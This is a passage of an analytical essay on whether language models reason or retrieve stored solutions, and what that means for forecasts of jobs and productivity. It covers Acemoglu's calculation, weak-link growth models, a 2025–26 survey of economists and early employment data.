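A high score on job tasks can't show whether a model reasons or retrieves, because people are mostly paid to solve problems that somebody has solved before. Thousands of people have written a staff rota, a quarterly sales summary or a letter to a late-paying customer, and many of these documents are online. A model that could only fill in stored templates might do much of this work well, since employers don't usually need it to be original.

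The MIT tasks favour familiar problems even more. GPT-4 selected tasks that suited a language model, and GPT-5 wrote the cases from one-line job descriptions. A language model asked for a realistic case will probably produce a typical one, without the odd details that make a real case difficult. Experienced workers confirmed that the cases were realistic and representative, but a model is also most likely to have a template for representative cases.

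Low scores don't settle the question either. An agent can fail a freelance project because it can't open a video file, and a model can fail one of Epoch's tasks because it makes poor choices about graphs. To test for retrieval, researchers would need pairs of equally long and difficult job tasks, with a standard solution for only one task in each pair. For example, they could give a model an ordinary contract to review, and the same contract with one unusual clause that makes the standard advice wrong. If newer models improved as much on the tasks without standard solutions as on those with them, that would be much better evidence of reasoning than equal gains on short and long tasks.

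## How labour forecasts depend on the answer

Even if the newest models passed that test, catching the unusual clause as reliably as they handled the ordinary contract, the result would not show how many lawyers would lose their jobs. That would also depend on whether firms found the models worth paying for and changed how they work, and on whether clients bought more legal advice once it got cheaper.

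### From capability to employment

Suppose various firms employ 100 bookkeepers in total, and models could do tasks that fill 60% of their time. A model is cheaper than a person for half of that time, even with set-up and checking included, and half of the firms adopt one. The same work then takes 15% fewer hours (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), so 85 bookkeepers can do it. If lower prices bring in 10% more business, the firms need 93 or 94. Business would have to grow by nearly 18% to keep all 100. New tasks, such as investigating entries the model flags, might bring back a few more jobs.

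If better reasoning let models do 90% of the work instead of 60%, the firms would need 77 or 78 people before any growth in business. If models stayed at 60% but every firm adopted them, the firms would need 70. In this example, full adoption reduces staffing more than a large gain in ability does.

In *Position*, Lee (2026) warns forecasters not to infer AI adoption from capability. A firm's decision also depends on its data, its managers' beliefs and whether the output is good enough for the next step in the work. Labour shortages can also affect adoption by leading firms to invest in AI.

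The dispute over retrieval is mostly about what share of tasks models can do, but it also affects cost, because someone has to check a model that fails on unusual cases. The dispute may matter most for new tasks. Lee notes that technology has historically reorganised work rather than eliminated it, partly because people moved into new kinds of jobs. A new job comes with few worked examples, so a model that only retrieves would do it badly until examples accumulated, while a model that reasons might do it from the start. In that case, the historical pattern would be much less reassuring.

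### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has made one of the most cautious forecasts. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs alongside those of 13 other forecasts.

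Acemoglu assumes that AI could do or speed up 20% of tasks, and that firms will find this profitable for 23% of those within ten years. That makes 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each one, and labour is a little over half of the total cost:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.53 \approx 0.0066$$

Productivity is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year. (An earlier draft had 0.71%.)

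He then lowers the estimate to 0.53%, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, while in harder tasks the right decision depends on many details of the situation. This is roughly the reduction he would get if a quarter of the affected tasks yielded only a fifth of the usual saving. The reduction is the part of the calculation closest to the retrieval view, but removing it because models can reason would raise forecast productivity growth over a decade by only 0.13 percentage points.

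The share of tasks matters much more. The table keeps Acemoglu's saving of 27% and varies how many tasks firms use AI for.

| Share of tasks | Labour freed, as a share of all labour costs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 27% | 14.3% |

The US labour force is about 167 million people. Acemoglu's figure corresponds to freeing the labour of 2 million of them, and the 50% row corresponds to freeing the labour of 22 million. Some of those people would move to other work, so these aren't forecasts of job losses.

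Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of the tasks AI can do would be profitable to automate comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to build a separate system for each job. A language model can switch between jobs without a new system, so the figure may be too low. Raising it to 100% would increase his forecast as much as raising the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to 87%. The forecast can therefore depend as much on the cost of automation as on what models can do.

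The 27% saving is also uncertain because it comes from experiments in which people worked with early AI assistants. A model that reliably finished a task alone would save nearly all of the labour. If models did half of all tasks at negligible cost and without help, the formula would give a productivity gain of 26.5%, or 2.4% a year, though the formula is an approximation that works poorly for changes this large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but interpreted the research on each input differently. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's.

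### Forecasts that assume general reasoning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. He gave this judgement in an interview, with no calculation to check. But AI could hardly cause that much unemployment so quickly unless it could do whole jobs, including their unusual parts.

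A 2024 model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumes that every task has a level of complexity, measured by the computation it takes, and that machines can do any task below a limit that rises exponentially. In one version, task complexity has no maximum, so some tasks are always left for people. In the main version, machines can do every task within 20 years. Economic growth then reaches about 18% a year. Everyone who wants a job still has one, but wages fall by about 85% because machines could do the same work.

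In this model, enough computation makes any task possible, which is a strong form of the case for scaling. If difficulty depends instead on how unfamiliar a task is, AI might remain unable to do many ordinary-looking jobs even with more computation. Wages would then fall later than the model predicts, or not at all.

Some forecasts of rapid economic growth don't require AI to automate every task. Cunningham quotes a description of an Epoch AI model in which growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. With some reasonable inputs, the model can produce average growth of 30% a year in the United States over the next ten years, though the model's lead developer, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally expect this.

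### The tasks that remain

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a very different result from a similar amount of automation. They treat the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks that machines can't do limit total output. They call these tasks weak links. If machines do some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

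$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of GDP that went to those tasks, and $\sigma$ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, with zero meaning not at all. Jones and Tonetti use $\sigma = 0.3$.

Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so even perfect automation of it would add less than 1%. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, makes up an estimated third of GDP. Automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by only 18% (the formula gives nearer 19%). Models could therefore reason as well as any office worker and still enlarge the economy by less than a fifth, at least at first. But the result depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

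Weak links limit growth in output, but they don't necessarily protect wages. The 18% gain leaves out what the displaced office workers do next. Suppose they all move into the remaining jobs, do them as well as the people already there, and were paid about the same before. If the amount of equipment stays fixed, output rises by about 48% under the same approach, while pay in those jobs falls by about 63% because twice as many people are competing for them. Employers would probably respond by buying more equipment, which would reverse some of the fall in pay.

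Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across private business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is just 13% above its existing trend. In this version, whether machines eventually do every task or never manage the last 3% makes no visible difference for 75 years. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes become infinite around 2060, so the model has presumably stopped describing a real economy. The rates come from a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti compiled by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic.

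Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the gap between the two groups largely to weak links. Whether better reasoning would remove these links depends on what they are. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a person still has to decide which one. A model with good judgement could take over that decision. But without a capable robot, it couldn't rewire an old building or help someone with dementia through a confused night.

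### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the public for their predictions. The survey described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

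| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% |

The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 58.3% by 2050, or to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. That would be the lowest rate since before most women had paid jobs. The AI experts' median forecast for rapid progress was almost the same, at 54%.

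Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They compare the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected 59.2%. The difference of 4.2 points is 60% of the fall from their baseline, the February 2026 rate of 62%, and 55% of the fall from 62.6%. They attribute the rest to an ageing population and other trends.

That baseline may understate AI's effect, because even the slow scenario includes AI that can do many day-long software jobs, so some of its decline could be due to AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 62.2% participation in 2050. If that projection is the baseline, rapid progress would account for the whole fall. However, the economists may expect ageing and lower immigration to have a bigger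 effect than the budget office does.

Economists put unemployment in 2050 at 6% in the rapid scenario, far below Amodei's range. They expected people who lose work to retire or stop looking, and people who have stopped looking don't count as unemployed. They were also very unsure. The median economist's 80% interval for labour force participation in that scenario ran from 45.5% to 61%, and the economists' pooled answers put the chance of it falling below 45% at about one in seven.

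### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, compared such forecasts and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human work. If he is right, finding out whether scaling brings new capabilities or only better retrieval would resolve much of the disagreement about jobs.

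Karger and colleagues tested this and came to the opposite conclusion. Respondents gave a low, a middle and a high forecast of participation, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and worked out what that person must expect if progress isn't rapid. For economists, 11–21% of these sets of answers were inconsistent, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. They then split the total variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread:

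$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid S)]}_{\text{within scenarios}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid S])}_{\text{between scenarios}}$$

$Y$ is the outcome and $S$ is the scenario. They split each part again, into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement among economists. For participation, the shares are:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome of a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
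| Disagreement about the outcome of a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the outcomes of AI progress affects labour forecasts far more than disagreement about progress itself, partly because a large difference in the probability of rapid progress can have a small effect on the overall forecast. If one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, and both think it would lower labour force participation by 4 percentage points, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.8 points.

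Karger and colleagues discuss some of the method's limits. Each scenario combines office skills with robotics, so two people who both imagine rapid progress may have different machines in mind. One may also picture AI that barely meets the description of rapid progress while the other pictures far more capable AI. In both cases, the method would count a disagreement about AI as one about the economy. The researchers think the effect is small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

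The 2050 figures have a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so two economists can agree on the scenario and still disagree about the next 20 years of AI progress. The method counts that disagreement, and any disagreement about ageing or immigration, as disagreement about AI's economic effects. The 2030 figures mostly avoid disagreement about later AI progress and show a similar pattern, but by then firms may not have had enough time to adopt new AI for differences in capability to matter much.

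Both conclusions could be right, because they concern different groups. Cunningham compared published forecasts, including some that assume machines will do everything. Few of the surveyed economists expected anything close to that, and three quarters gave the rapid scenario a chance of 20% or less. Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu and the optimists partly share a view of how the economy works but apply it to different kinds of AI.

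Some economists may also not have fully imagined the rapid scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that in two years of working on the economics of AI he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He now thinks it might happen and that "things would go bananas". The surveyed economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical graphs in the survey may have kept forecasts too close to the past.

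If the economists are right about AI's effects, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lower the overall forecast from 58.3% to about 56.9%, a difference of nearly 4 million people at today's population. This rough calculation uses the forecast of 55.0% under rapid progress and the 58.8% or so that the overall forecast implies otherwise. The 80% interval within the rapid scenario is much wider, covering about 42 million people.

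### Displacement without reasoning, and reasoning without displacement

Even if language models only retrieve known solutions, most jobs aren't necessarily safe. Machines that can't reason have replaced workers for centuries. Jones and Tonetti mention combine harvesters, each of which replaced dozens of farm workers, and the software and simple machines that replaced typists and elevator operators. If most paid work consists of problems that somebody has already solved, a model that retrieves solutions well could replace a lot of it. The MIT projection of high success rates on written tasks by 2030 doesn't depend on whether models reason.

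The main obstacle to replacing people with such a model is telling which cases are unusual. Suppose a clerk spends 10 minutes on each of 100 insurance claims, and a model handles 95 of them correctly. If the model can pick out the other five, the clerk's work falls by 95%, from 1,000 minutes to 50. If it can't, the clerk has to check every claim. At 4 minutes a check, plus 10 minutes for each of the five that went wrong, that takes 450 minutes, so a model with the same accuracy reduces the work by only 55%.

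Nor would the ability to reason necessarily lead to mass unemployment. Many of the economists in the survey expected slow adoption, citing shortages of energy and chips and the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They estimated that generative AI would assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 overall, and only 24% even with rapid progress.

However, the comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic about AI. Factories had to replace machinery and rearrange their floors to get the full benefit of electric motors. A model that can do a remote employee's job can use the same computer, and it could also help integrate itself into the firm. Better reasoning would therefore speed up adoption as well as extend what models can do, which makes the survey's clean distinction between capability and economics hard to maintain. Some delays would remain,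 because laws may require a licensed person to sign off on a decision and customers may want a person to hold responsible.

Reasoning also matters for the most extreme growth forecasts because many of them rely on AI to speed up research. If models keep falling well short of people at inventing methods for AI research, that speedup will be smaller, even if the models replace many workers in routine jobs.

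### Employment so far

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers saw little effect. Karger and colleagues contrast this with a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), which found similar declines among young workers but no link between the declines and whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. Something other than AI may therefore have caused them. But the Danish comparison could miss an effect of AI, for example if firms that don't use AI lose business to firms that do.

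Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that pay rose in the jobs exposed to AI even as employment fell, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages there hadn't fallen. If AI were making most of these workers easy to replace, their pay would probably have started to drop, though employers rarely cut pay quickly.

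Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found little change in the overall mix of occupations, and any effect on total employment is still hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. The data are also poor. Lee notes that official surveys have falling response rates, appear late and contain little detail about tasks, while private companies own much of the data on AI use.

Better employment data wouldn't show whether models reason. Firms tend to give new staff the most routine work, so a model that only filled in templates would replace them first. A model that reasoned well might have the same effect if employers trusted it only with routine work. A fall in employment among experienced people who handle unusual cases would be stronger evidence of reasoning, though firms might instead be cutting costs and accepting worse decisions.

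### Whether 14% is too low

Nobody can score the survey's forecasts for 2030 yet, but there are reasons to think 14% was too low a probability for rapid progress. The economists answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and most of the year's other results on open problems. Karger and colleagues report that another panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, already gave rapid progress a higher chance. Its economic forecasts were hardly different, though, which fits their finding that views about AI account for little of the spread in forecasts.

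Proofs are limited evidence about the rapid scenario, which also includes robots that can help in any home or factory and requires AI to be as cheap and reliable as people. A proof that cost millions of dollars to find is weak evidence that AI can do a clerk's work for less than a clerk's pay. By 2030 AI might be able to do nearly all office work while robots remain clumsy, which wouldn't fit any of the three scenarios well. Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive work is closer to that case than any of the survey's forecasts are.
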